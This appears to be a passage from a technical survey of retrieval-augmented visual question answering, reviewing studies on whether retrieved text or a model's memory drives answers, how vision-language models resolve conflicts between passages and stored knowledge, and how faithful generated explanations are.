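Lin and Byrne (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge*, built a system called RA-VQA around T5, a language model that accepts only text. They turned each picture into text by listing its objects and their attributes, adding a caption, and copying out any visible writing. Their tests show how the score rises as T5 receives more information:

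| Input to T5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 28.05 |
| Question and objects | 40.95 |
| Question and full description of the picture | 46.16 |
| The same, with 5 documents from a retriever trained separately | 51.22 |
| The same, with 5 documents from a retriever trained with T5 | 53.81 |

T5 reached more than half of the final score without any information about the picture or any retrieved document. Knowledge stored in its parameters presumably helped, as did patterns learned from the training questions, such as which answers are common.

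Lin and Byrne also counted individual questions, as in the invented example but with real results. With 50 documents, RA-VQA gave an accepted answer to 59.41% of the questions. This includes 42.09% of all questions that a version without retrieval also got right, and 17.32% that it got wrong. So about 71% of RA-VQA's correct answers fall into the undecided group. Lin and Byrne trained the two versions separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the documents. A model trained without documents may come to rely more on its memory than one that always has them.

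They found that the same ambiguity can mislead a retriever during training. In the standard method, the system estimates the probability of an answer by combining the results from several documents:

P(answer) = sum over documents of P(document) × P(answer | document)

Here P(document) reflects how highly the retriever ranks a document. Training is meant to make the correct answer more likely, so it should raise the ranking of documents that help. But if T5 can answer without help, training may also raise the ranking of a useless document. Lin and Byrne saw this happen during training with documents that did not contain the answer. The system trained this way found a document containing an accepted answer for 82.34% of questions, compared with 81.25% for a system with a fixed retriever. Yet the share of questions it answered correctly only with retrieval was lower, at 12.28% compared with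 15.01%.

RA-VQA raises a document's ranking only if the document contains an accepted answer and T5 also answers correctly. This avoids the worst mistakes, but it doesn't test whether T5 needed the document. For example, a document about fire hydrants would still move up the ranking if T5 would have given the same correct answer without it.

A year earlier, Luo and colleagues had tested LXMERT, a network trained on pictures and text, as a simple baseline without outside knowledge. To their surprise, it scored 36.2, higher than ConceptBert (33.7) and KRISP (32.3), which both used knowledge graphs.

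LXMERT had a large advantage from its earlier training on other visual question answering datasets. Without that training, it scored 18.9. KRISP also improved to 38.9 after training on one such dataset, according to a table in *Combo of Thinking and Observing for Outside-Knowledge VQA* (Si, Mo and colleagues, 2023). The comparison between the two models is better evidence that training matters a great deal than that retrieved facts are useless. KRISP's score alone doesn't show how much the facts contributed.

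Luo and colleagues' best system, which copies answers from retrieved text, scored 39.2, while LXMERT with a caption and no retrieved text scored 37.8. When they deleted every retrieved text that did not contain an accepted answer, their system's score rose to 59.22. Part of this gain comes from the test itself, since choosing texts this way requires knowing the answers and makes the right words much easier to copy. Still, the result shows that the reader could use good text when it had it.

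In *KAT*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) directly compared explicit knowledge, which is looked up, with implicit knowledge, which is stored in a language model. The explicit knowledge came from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. KAT matched parts of the picture with short entries such as "Coca-Cola, carbonated brown colored soft drink". For the implicit knowledge, they gave GPT-3 a caption and the question, and asked it for an answer and then for supporting evidence. A version of T5 combined both kinds of knowledge and produced the final answer.

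KAT scored 44.25 with only the Wikidata entries, 49.72 with only GPT-3's output, and 53.09 with both. Adding either source to the other raised the score by much less than that source scored alone, most likely because either one was enough to answer many of the same questions. When KAT answers one of those questions correctly, the answer might have come from the Wikidata entry shown to the user or from GPT-3's suggestion.

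The better source varied by subject. Wikidata scored higher on brands and products (41.7 against 38.2) and on weather and climate (51.7 against 46.3), while GPT-3 scored higher on plants and animals (51.5 against 42.2). Combining them helped most with geography, history, language and culture, where the score rose from 45.6 with the better source alone to 55.8 with both. A displayed entry is more likely to have affected the answer to questions on these subjects than on others.

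Si and colleagues combined four sources: Wikipedia passages, GPT-3, a VLM called OFA, and earlier training on a general dataset. With 75 passages per question, the Wikipedia text contained an accepted answer for 85.26% of the test questions, compared with 61.51% for GPT-3's output and 66.75% for OFA's. But removing Wikipedia lowered the score only from 57.57 to 56.18, while removing OFA lowered it by 4.86 points.

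The system was evidently poor at turning passages into answers. In a separate test with one source at a time, the version with Wikipedia was clearly less accurate than the versions with GPT-3 or OFA. This is understandable, because GPT-3 and OFA each propose an answer in a few words, while with Wikipedia the system has to find one in 75 passages. A passage may also contain an accepted answer by chance, especially if the answer is a common word like "red".

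The small drop of 1.39 points is the net result of many changes in both directions. Si and colleagues report that removing any one of the four sources makes at least 10.85% of the correct answers wrong. The full system gave an accepted answer to 62.33% of the questions, so removing Wikipedia must have made the answers to at least 6.8% of the questions wrong. But the share with accepted answers fell by only 1.53 points, so the answers to at least 5% of the questions must have changed from wrong to right. If Si and colleagues retrained the system for each comparison, as is usual, some of these changes were due to chance. Even so, the passages probably affected more answers than the overall score suggests, and some of their effects were harmful.

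### Supplying the correct facts

A reader may ignore its passages because they are bad. *Find The Gap* (Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tests what happens with good ones, using KRVQA, a dataset of 157,201 questions generated from templates. Each question comes with the exact triples needed to answer it. Some of the triples describe the picture and others come from an external knowledge base.

A version of GPT-3 received the question, a caption, 32 solved examples and facts written as sentences. The facts came from a retriever in some tests and were the correct ones recorded in the dataset in others. Without added facts, the model answered 19.8% of the questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy with added facts.

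| Facts added | Found by the retriever | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| External facts only | 21.6 | 36.6 |
| Facts about the picture only | 37.4 | 58.6 |
| Both | 40.5 | 87.9 |

GPT-3 gained 68.1 points when Barezi and Kordjamshidi gave it both kinds of correct facts, so at least 77% of its correct answers must have depended on those facts. This is far stronger evidence of dependence than any from OK-VQA, partly because the templates produce questions that are hard to answer from general knowledge. Memory is rarely enough to answer them, so few answers have two sufficient causes.

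Correct external facts added 16.8 points and correct picture facts added 38.8, but the two together added 68.1, which is 12.5 more than the sum of their separate gains. The extra points probably come from questions that need both kinds of fact, just as the argument about Mukden Palace needs two premises. For those questions, an external fact displayed alone would be an incomplete explanation even if GPT-3 had used it.

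These tests measure how well a model can read when it is almost given the answer, since for many of the questions one of the correct triples contains the answer itself. GPT-3 was right on 98.09% of the questions that need one triple, but only 80.68% of those that need two. The facts about the pictures also came from human annotators. When Barezi and Kordjamshidi generated them automatically, the retriever's top result was right only about 19% of the time, down from 60% with the annotators' facts, so a working system would fall much further short of 87.9%.

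### When retrieved material spoils a correct answer

Retrieved text can also affect an answer by making it worse. Compagnoni and colleagues gave the smaller, three-billion-parameter version of the original VLM all the unfiltered passages from the 20 retrieved articles. Its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 19.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 18.3% to 10.1% on InfoSeek. The passages therefore caused the model to miss at least about 45% of the InfoSeek questions it could answer correctly without them. When the critic filtered the passages, accuracy rose to 38.0% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 27.0% on InfoSeek.

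Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, try to predict when this will happen. Their system retrieves pictures instead of passages, by searching Google for images similar to the user's and giving the VLM a screenshot of the results. In one example, the VLM correctly identifies a plant's family as Lamiaceae, the mint family, from the original picture alone. When it is also given the screenshot, which shows a similar-looking plant called horehound, it changes its answer to "the horehound family".

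To decide whether to use the screenshot, the system runs the VLM with and without it and records some of the network's internal values. A small classifier uses these values to predict whether both answers are wrong, only the answer with retrieval is right, only the answer without it is right, or both are right. The system keeps or drops the screenshot based on this prediction. Researchers call this adaptive retrieval.

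Du and colleagues do not report how common each outcome was, but their scores imply minimums. The adaptive system can only choose between two answers, so whenever it is right, at least one of those answers is right. On OK-VQA, the VLM Idefics2 scored 56.7% with retrieval and 60.1% with the adaptive system, so for at least 3.4% of the questions, the answer was right without the screenshot and wrong with it. The same reasoning gives a minimum for the share of questions answered correctly only with retrieval.

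| VLM and dataset | No retrieval | Always retrieve | Adaptive | Spoiled, at least | Rescued, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2, OK-VQA | 58.7 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Idefics2, InfoSeek | 14.2 | 17.2 | 20.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Idefics3, OK-VQA | 46.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, OK-VQA | 58.5 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

These minimums assume that each VLM gives the same answers in every test. The true figures could be much higher, because the classifier misses some answers it could have saved.

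The classifier does not solve the problem of two sufficient causes, because when it predicts that both answers will be right, it does not indicate which source the VLM would use. Du and colleagues tried two policies for these cases. The "optimistic" policy uses the screenshot unless the classifier predicts harm. The "pessimistic" policy uses it only when the classifier predicts that the VLM will fail without it.

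Du and colleagues compare the two policies only on accuracy. The pessimistic policy did better on OK-VQA, and the optimistic policy did better on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA. But the choice also affects how often a displayed source is part of the true explanation for an answer. This would happen more often under the pessimistic policy, because the user would see retrieved material mainly when the VLM needed it. Under the optimistic policy, many of the displayed sources would accompany answers that the VLM could have given alone.

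Retrieval can do enough harm to cancel its benefits. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CrossModalQA* with 1,863 questions that require both articles and pictures. Unlike in ordinary KB-VQA, the questions are text only, and the system has to find the pictures it needs among 4,431, along with text from 4,987 Wikipedia articles. Some questions describe how something looks and ask for a fact about it. Others give facts that identify something and ask how it looks, or require comparing several pictures.

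Cai and colleagues built the questions from a graph that links things, facts and pictures. They measure the length of a question's reasoning by the number of links between the answer and the most distant piece of evidence, which averages 3.5. Existing retrieval systems often found only part of the evidence. They sometimes did worse than a VLM answering from memory, because the material they found was incomplete and distracting. Supplying all the necessary text and pictures raised accuracy substantially, and by more than using a larger model to write the answers.

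Their measures of retrieval show how easily a display could hide the problem. One measure, Hit, counts a search as successful if it finds at least one necessary item. Another, Recall, is the share of the necessary items that it finds:

Recall = (necessary items found) / (all necessary items)

Suppose a question needs two articles and two pictures, and the system finds only one of the articles, giving it a Hit score of 1 and a Recall of 0.25. The user would see a relevant article beside the answer, but the VLM must have remembered or guessed the rest. Removing the article might well change the answer, showing that the answer depended on it, but the article would still be only a quarter of the explanation.

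## When the retrieved text contradicts what the model knows

In a context-memory conflict, the retrieved text and the model's memory support different answers, which avoids the ambiguity of removal tests. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, the answer "Tokyo" shows that the model followed the passage, and "Paris" shows that it relied on its memory.

This works only if the researcher knows what the model would have answered without the passage. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 text-only language models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. When asked who wrote a book, several small models almost never gave the true author, but they could not name any of the authors without the false statement either. Although their answers look like strict reliance on the text, these models had no memory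 for it to contradict.

### The same subject as a name and as a picture

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, ran this kind of test on VLMs. They compiled 37,970 pairs, each with a well-known subject and a false statement about it. The false statements cover a celebrity's occupation, birth year or nationality in 2,856 pairs; a building's country, completion year or architect in 16,230; and an artwork's artist or current location in 18,884. The false details are believable. For example, a wrong completion year is within 20 years of the right one.

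Each prompt contains a short passage with the false detail, then the subject, then a question. The passage always names the subject. After the passage, the subject appears as a name in one version of the prompt and as a picture in the other, and everything else stays almost the same. The prompt includes an instruction to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge. A separate language model then sorts the answers by whether they match the true fact, the passage, or neither.

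Paraselli and colleagues tested seven models from three families, Gemma 3, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They kept a pair only if the model could name the subject from its picture and answer the question correctly without the passage, both from the picture and from the name. Only about 1,100 to 2,600 pairs per model remained. The table shows the percentage of these pairs for which the models still gave the true, memorised answer when the passage contradicted it.

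| Model | Artist, named | Artist, pictured | Building's country, named | Building's country, pictured | Occupation, named | Occupation, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.95 | 52.19 | 21.81 | 34.80 | 25.61 | 60.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24.24 | 63.64 | 80.88 | 83.39 | 42.95 | 59.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.52 | 24.45 | 35.17 | 55.51 | 14.37 | 21.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.56 | 37.41 | 2.23 | 83.04 | 9.65 | 24.56 |
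| Gemma-3-27B | 13.10 | 6.67 | 3.59 | 2.94 | 11.57 | 13.22 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.93 | 74.54 | 88.76 | 98.88 | 48.91 | 77.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.40 | 84.73 | 91.11 | 98.33 | 59.80 | 74.51 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never answered with the artist it had learned when the prompt named the painting, but did so more than half the time when the prompt showed it, although the passage was the same and the model could identify every one of these paintings. Gemma-3-27B is the exception. How often it answered from memory never differed by more than 6.5 points between named and shown subjects for any kind of question, and for artists it relied on memory slightly more when the prompt gave the name. Size alone does not explain this, because the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still showed a gap.

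The gap also depends on the kind of fact. For Gemma-3-12B, it was about 81 points for the countries of buildings and zero for birth years, where the model gave the memorised year 2.94% of the time in both versions. Some categories are too small to be informative, such as architects for Ministral-3-8B, where only ten pairs passed the filter.

In KB-VQA, the subject is usually shown in a picture rather than named. If a reader's answers follow the passages in a test with named subjects, the result could greatly overstate how often passages determine the answers to visual questions. Results from text-only systems, where every subject has a name, could overstate it too.

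The filter also limits the findings to subjects the models know very well. A model may have no completion year in memory for an obscure church, so the passage would have nothing to contradict.

### What happens inside the network

Paraselli and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap inside three of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B. A VLM splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or small patches of a picture. It represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a long series of layers. Each layer has two main parts:

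- **Attention** moves information between tokens. Through attention, the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" in the question can take in information from the passage.
- **The multilayer perceptron (MLP)** is a small network that works on each token separately. Earlier research found that MLPs in the early and middle layers add stored facts to the tokens of a subject, and that attention in later layers then picks out the fact needed for the answer.

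To measure which source is winning, Paraselli and colleagues use a margin:

M = log P(memory answer) − log P(passage answer)

M is about 1.4 if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% and "Tokyo" 20%, and about −1.4 if those probabilities are reversed. The margin can show a shift in the probabilities even when the model's answer stays the same.

They first switched off the MLPs at the subject's tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time. For pictured subjects, M fell sharply, so the models moved towards the passage. The largest drop came from the early layers in Qwen and Gemma and from around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. For named subjects, M changed much less. The MLPs evidently contributed a good deal to the memorised answer for pictured subjects and little for named ones.

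This could be because the MLPs always contribute less for names, or because they contribute just as much until the passage suppresses them. To find out, Paraselli and colleagues blocked the subject's tokens from attending to the passage, while the rest of the network could still use it. With named subjects, M rose steeply, meaning the memorised answer became much more likely again. They then repeated the block but restored the MLP outputs from a normal run, and most of the rise disappeared. Attention to the passage therefore works largely by reducing what the MLPs add. With pictured subjects, the block made little difference because the passage had barely suppressed the MLPs.

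Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. A name in the question matches the same name in the passage from the first layer on, so the conflict can affect the MLPs early. A picture of the Eiffel Tower starts as patches of colour and shape. The network needs many layers to turn these into something that resembles the tower's name, and by then the MLPs have already added the stored facts.

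They tested this explanation by running the network without the passage, taking the picture's representation from a later layer, and inserting it into the first layer. The network could then process the passage with the subject already identified. The share of memorised answers fell close to the level for named subjects. In Gemma-3-27B, blocking attention to the passage raised M for pictures as well as names, as the explanation predicts for a model with almost no gap.

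It is unclear how early MLPs can supply facts about the subject if the network identifies the picture only in later layers. Switching off those MLPs might make "Paris" less likely because the network no longer recognises the tower, not because it loses facts about it. Inserting later representations therefore provides better evidence for the timing explanation than switching off the MLPs does.

### Written reasoning and a picture in the passage

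If slow recognition causes the gap, writing down the subject's name before answering might close it. Paraselli and colleagues asked the three models to identify the subject, consider both the passage and their own knowledge, and then answer. The table shows the percentage of memorised answers.

| Model | Named, direct answer | Named, with reasoning | Pictured, direct answer | Pictured, with reasoning |
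|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.43 | 15.34 | 35.56 | 42.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.47 | 15.17 | 31.68 | 31.12 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.05 | 2.50 | 62.02 | 33.14 |

The reasoning did little to close the gap between questions with names and questions with pictures. Ministral gave far fewer memorised answers than before, but the drop was the same for both kinds of question, so its gap stayed at about 30 points. Gemma's gap narrowed only because it gave more memorised answers to questions with names. Qwen's gap grew slightly.

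Replacing the subject's name in the passage with a picture worked better. Instead of stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, the passage showed a photograph of the tower and stated that "the entity pictured" is in Tokyo. When the question used the same photograph, all three models followed the passage more often, nearly as often as they had with names. The effect was weaker when the passage and the question used different photographs of the same subject. When the question named the subject, the models gave more memorised answers than before.

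Whether the model follows the passage therefore seems to depend on how closely the subject in the question resembles the subject in the passage. A KB-VQA system could use this by giving the reader the article's photograph along with its text. This would probably help only a little, because a user's picture is rarely identical to the one in Wikipedia.

### Identities, meanings and facts

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses passages of this kind throughout. Its test set, MMKC-Bench, contains 1,573 pieces of knowledge and 3,381 images. In the basic test, the model receives an image with a false description, followed by a question about the same subject. The description may give the wrong identity (calling the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower), the wrong meaning (describing an "OK" gesture as a rejection) or a wrong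 fact (giving a false birth year for Elon Musk).

Jia and colleagues compare each answer with the one the model gave without the false description. The table covers open-ended questions. The first number in each cell is the share of answers that stayed the same, and the second is the share that followed the false text. The remaining answers did neither.

| False description | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
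|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.02 |
| Wrong meaning | 0.13 / 0.48 | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.05 |
| Wrong fact | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 0.47 |

Averaged over all the questions, each model kept its original answer more often than it followed the text. Jia and colleagues conclude that VLMs favour their internal knowledge over external evidence. That conclusion is too broad for KB-VQA, where retrieved text mostly supplies facts about a subject, because all three models followed the text more often on questions about such facts.

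The results for identity need a different interpretation, because the picture contradicts the text as well as the model's memory does. The user's picture plainly shows the Empire State Building, so a model that rejects the name "Eiffel Tower" may be relying on the picture. In *KOALA*, Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) found that VLMs rely heavily on pictures in a related test. They edited the pictures, for example by changing the colour of a horse, and the models gave the original answer only about 20% of the time. Memory was only a weak challenge to the picture in this test, though, since a model has little reason to have memorised the colour of one horse in one photograph.

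The question format also affects how often a model keeps its original answer. When Jia and colleagues offered four options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its original answer to 50% of the factual questions, compared with 26% when it had to write the answer itself. The options always included the original answer, which may have made it easier to recall. Within the Qwen family, larger models kept their original answers more often, and Fouilhé and colleagues found the same general trend in text-only models.

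Jia and colleagues also asked the models whether a description conflicted with their own knowledge. On average, the models were right 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected only 51% of the wrong facts. Some of its answers may have followed the false text because it had not learned the correct facts well enough. Jia and colleagues report detection and answers separately, so their figures do not show whether the models rejected the same statements they identified as false.

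### The same passage as words or as an image

A VLM can also receive a passage as an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned page. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models the same passage as text and as an image. The questions were written and did not involve photographs. They asked each question five times without a passage and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a passage contradicting that answer, asked three more times, and counted the model as following the passage only if all three answers matched it.

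They compare the two forms with a normalised gap:

G = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text)

F_image and F_text are the percentages of questions on which the model followed the passage when it was presented as an image and as text, respectively. If a model followed 60% of the image passages and 40% of the text passages, G would be 20.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a G of 42.86 on the ConflictQA dataset and 22.63 on the NQ-Swap dataset, so it followed the passage considerably more often when the passage was an image. GPT-4o had a G of 9.75 on ConflictQA and −14.74 on NQ-Swap. All ten open models stayed within ten points of zero on ConflictQA, a much smaller effect than Paraselli and colleagues found. The two experiments are compatible because Lee and colleagues changed the form of the passage, while Paraselli and colleagues changed the form of the subject in the question.

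The differences became far larger when Lee and colleagues supplied a text and an image that supported two different false answers. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a G of −68.98 when the image came first and 73.82 when the text came first, so it mostly followed whichever source came last. Eight of the 13 models reversed their preference in this way on ConflictQA, and six did on NQ-Swap. When a system displays two sources beside an answer, their order in the input may be part of the true explanation for that answer, and a user could not learn that from reading either source.

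Even the way a model prepares its images can matter. Lee and colleagues split a Qwen model's images the way LLaVA, another model family, does, without changing Qwen's parameters. Its G on NQ-Swap fell from 9.71 to −37.23, close to the −34.92 of the LLaVA model in the comparison.

Attempts to make the models more consistent had limited success. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to consider both sources reduced its imbalance, but the same instruction raised GPT-5.4's G from 1.80 to 71.26 when the image came first. Extra training on conflicting evidence lowered Qwen's preference for a final image from 73.82 to 52.04 but barely changed its preference for a final text.

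### Conflicts in real searches

All these conflicts are artificial, and real retrieved text rarely contains errors as obvious as placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters for text-only models in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites and used search engines to find evidence about them. Half of the automatically retrieved texts took no clear position on the claim or lacked enough information to settle it. The texts were also longer and more hedged than those in a popular artificial dataset, and contradicted the model's memory less often. Hagström and colleagues conclude that artificial datasets inflate estimates of how strongly models use the text they receive.

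Artificial prompts can also be very sensitive to wording. Fouilhé and colleagues found that one model's share of memorised answers changed by as much as 95 percentage points when they rephrased the question as a sentence to complete, beginning with "Of course". They also inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93% in one model but lowered it in some others. A percentage from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. The comparison between names and pictures is less affected because both versions use the same template, but other wording could make the gap larger or smaller.

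Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CC-VQA*, studied conflicts that arise in ordinary KB-VQA by running Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 InfoSeek questions with and without retrieved passages. They report that retrieval changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 16.82% of cases and a correct answer to a wrong one in 10.53%. They do not make clear what the second percentage is out of, and the two figures fit poorly with the overall rise in InfoSeek accuracy from 23.7% to 41.8%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the passages clearly replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

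Many retrieved passages that contradict what the model knows are probably accurate but about the wrong thing, such as a mushroom that resembles the one in the picture. The model should reject these passages. Following them often would be a fault, even though it would make the displayed passage a more faithful explanation of the model's answer.

Hong and colleagues' method, also called CC-VQA, uses the picture to decide between the sources:

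1. The VLM writes its own answer and some background knowledge, which the system treats as one more passage.
2. For each passage, the VLM describes which visible features bear on what the passage claims.
3. The VLM summarises the features that separate the competing answers, such as the shape of a mushroom's stem.
4. The system scores every sentence for relevance, and the VLM answers with more weight on the relevant ones.

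The relevance score is an average:

relevance = ½ × (similarity to the question + similarity to the picture)

CC-VQA gives a sentence less weight by compressing the positions of its tokens. A language model normally numbers tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on, but CC-VQA advances the count by only half a step per token in the least relevant sentences. It also adjusts the probability of each next word according to how strongly the sources conflict.

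With CC-VQA, the rate of newly wrong answers fell from 10.53% to 7.69%, and the rate of newly correct ones rose from 16.82% to 18.63%. Accuracy on the full InfoSeek test rose from 41.8% to 45.1%. On the 10,000 questions, the comparison of visible features accounted for just over half of the improvement. The method also raised accuracy from 55.3% to 66.5% when Hong and colleagues inserted the correct section of the right article among the passages, so it does more than help the model ignore bad text.

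The summary of visible features could be valuable in an explanation because it gives a reason to think the picture shows one mushroom and not the other. However, Hong and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the summary determined the answer. A researcher could test this by changing the summary to favour the other mushroom. If the model does override a passage, an accurate display would have to mark that passage as rejected or leave it out.

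Whether a model should follow the text also depends on what the user asked for. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which deals with text-only models, contrasts a question that begins "Based on this document" with one that asks for the model's own knowledge. The same false passage should determine the answer to the first and have no effect on the second. *Task Matters* (2025) adds that blind reliance on supplied text could be particularly harmful when people use language models as evaluators. Paraselli and colleagues' prompt asks the model to use both sources, so neither "Paris" nor "Tokyo" is strictly a mistake. Their percentages measure which source prevailed, so a low score for following the passage doesn't mean the model showed poor judgement.

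### When the text and the memory agree

Most displayed passages do not contradict what the model knows, and a model may behave differently when it does not have to choose between two answers. For this reason, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) argue in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that conflict tests confuse the source of an answer with how a model chooses between conflicting answers.

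They trained a classifier to recognise from a model's internal values whether an answer came from the passage or the model's memory, using three text-only models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each training example had only one source available. If a model could recall a name, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to use its memory. If it could not, they left the name in. On questions that the model could answer from either source, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage.

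The classifier attributed 92% of the answers to memory when the passage was irrelevant, so it does more than detect that a passage is present. But its score fell to 0.724 when Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage, so the right word alone seems to influence it. The passages in the 87.1% result also contained the right word, which may have inflated that figure.

In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) also studied text-only models of about this size but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They identified two directions in a model's internal values, one associated with the supplied text and one with memory, and measured how far each answer lay along them. Answers lay further along the text direction when the sources conflicted and further along the memory direction when they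 agreed.

Islam and colleagues have the stronger evidence that their measure reflects something the model uses, because changing the internal values along the two directions changed the answers as expected. Their comparison between conflict and agreement is weaker. Most of the conflicting examples came from datasets of false statements about encyclopedic facts, while the agreeing ones came from questions about common sense and elementary science, so the models may have relied on memory for the second group because of its subject matter. Running both methods on the same questions would help settle the disagreement.

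For pictures, the timing explanation suggests that the passage and the model's memory may often both contribute to an answer. In Paraselli and colleagues' experiments, the MLPs kept adding stored facts about a pictured subject even when the passage contradicted them. The network should be even less likely to suppress those facts when the passage correctly places the tower in Paris. The answer "Paris" could then come from both the passage and memory, and a display that credits only the passage would omit part of the cause.

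## Explanations written from retrieved knowledge

A fact that determines an answer can still explain it poorly to the reader. Suppose someone asks where two people in a film still are, and a system answers "in a hospital room" and displays the fact "hospital has nurses". The fact is relevant, but it doesn't describe the picture, so the user has to work out the connection. Some systems therefore use the knowledge they find to write an explanation, such as "There are hospital beds and nurses in the room." This sentence connects the fact with the picture, but a neural network wrote it, and the explanation may not match what led to the answer.

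### The order of the answer and the explanation

How much a written explanation can reveal depends partly on when the system writes it. With e for the explanation and K for the retrieved knowledge, a system that answers first works like this:

1. Choose a using P(a | I, q, K).
2. Choose e using P(e | I, q, K, a).

The explanation cannot have influenced the answer, because the model had already answered. It is still faithful if the model used the hydrant fact to answer "Firefighting" and then wrote that fact down, but the model could write the same sentence after a guess.

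A system that explains first reverses the steps:

1. Choose e using P(e | I, q, K).
2. Choose a using P(a | I, q, K, e).

When the model takes the explanation as an input, the explanation can be part of what causes the answer. It may also have no effect, because the model also receives the picture, question and retrieved knowledge, and can answer from those alone.

Withholding the picture from the model that gives the answer removes one of these shortcuts. Schwenk and colleagues tried this with A-OKVQA. One model wrote a rationale from the picture and question, and GPT-3 answered using only the question and the rationale. It scored 15.81%, compared with 11.49% when given only the question. Replacing the rationale with an ordinary caption gave 15.79%, so the rationales helped about as much as a plain description of the picture.

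Some systems generate the answer and explanation together, but one still comes first because language models write one word at a time. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering Referring to Outside Knowledge* (Zhu, Togo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that always writes the answer, then "because", then the explanation. Five captioning models describe the picture, and the system uses their captions, but not the user's question, to find three short descriptions in Wikidata. A language model then writes the output from the picture, captions, descriptions and question.

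For a picture of a bedroom, the search returned the Wikidata description "small bedside table with compartments", and the system wrote "Bedroom because there is a bed and nightstand." An earlier system that used only the picture had mentioned just the bed. Zhu and colleagues take examples like this as evidence that their system used the retrieved information. They may be right, since none of the five captions mentions a nightstand, but the system could also have recognised the nightstand in the picture. Replacing the description would help to settle which it was. Even if the description supplied the word, it may have affected only the explanation, because the system had already written "Bedroom".

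Zhu and colleagues argue that using a single model keeps the answer and explanation consistent, whereas a separate explainer may not follow the logic of the model that answered. But a single model could still produce the two from different internal information.

The results suggest that the Wikidata descriptions made little difference. The system answered 69.5% of questions correctly with them and 68.5% without them, and its explanations scored about the same either way. But the test required little outside knowledge. Its questions came from VQA-X, a set of everyday questions, such as "What room is this?", with human-written explanations.

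*Knowledge-Augmented Visual Question Answering With Natural Language Explanation* (2024) describes KICNLE, a system that alternates between answering and explaining to make the answer and explanation agree. Guided by retrieved knowledge, it writes an answer, uses the answer to write an explanation, and uses the explanation to write a new answer. The explanation can therefore influence the final answer, but it is itself based on an earlier one. If that earlier answer was a guess, KICNLE may write an explanation that justifies it, then repeat the guess on the basis of that explanation.

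### Scoring explanations against human ones

Zhu and colleagues scored their explanations by comparing the wording with explanations that people had written. One such score, BLEU-1, is roughly

(generated words that also appear in the human explanation) / (all generated words)

Suppose a person wrote "people use a hydrant for fighting fires". The sentence "people use a hydrant for watering gardens" shares five of its seven words and scores about 0.71. "Firefighters connect their hoses to it" is a much better explanation, but it shares no words and scores 0. More sophisticated scores compare longer phrases or meanings, but they still measure similarity to a human-written text.

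*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) compared ten of these scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The best had a correlation of only 0.293 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On VCR, a set of questions about film scenes, the best correlation was 0.138. These low correlations are understandable because people can explain the same answer in different ways. If the answer to "Is the girl happy?" is yes, the reason could be her big smile or the goal her team just scored.

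Kayser and colleagues therefore rely mainly on human ratings. Each rater first answers the question, and the researchers discard the rating if that answer is wrong. The rater then judges whether the explanation justifies the correct answer. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Three people rate each explanation, and the average becomes a score out of 100.

This method is much better at detecting whether an explanation supports the answer. But the raters, like the examiners who scored Ahab's reasons, have no evidence about how the model reached the answer, so their ratings partly measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues leave faithfulness to future work.

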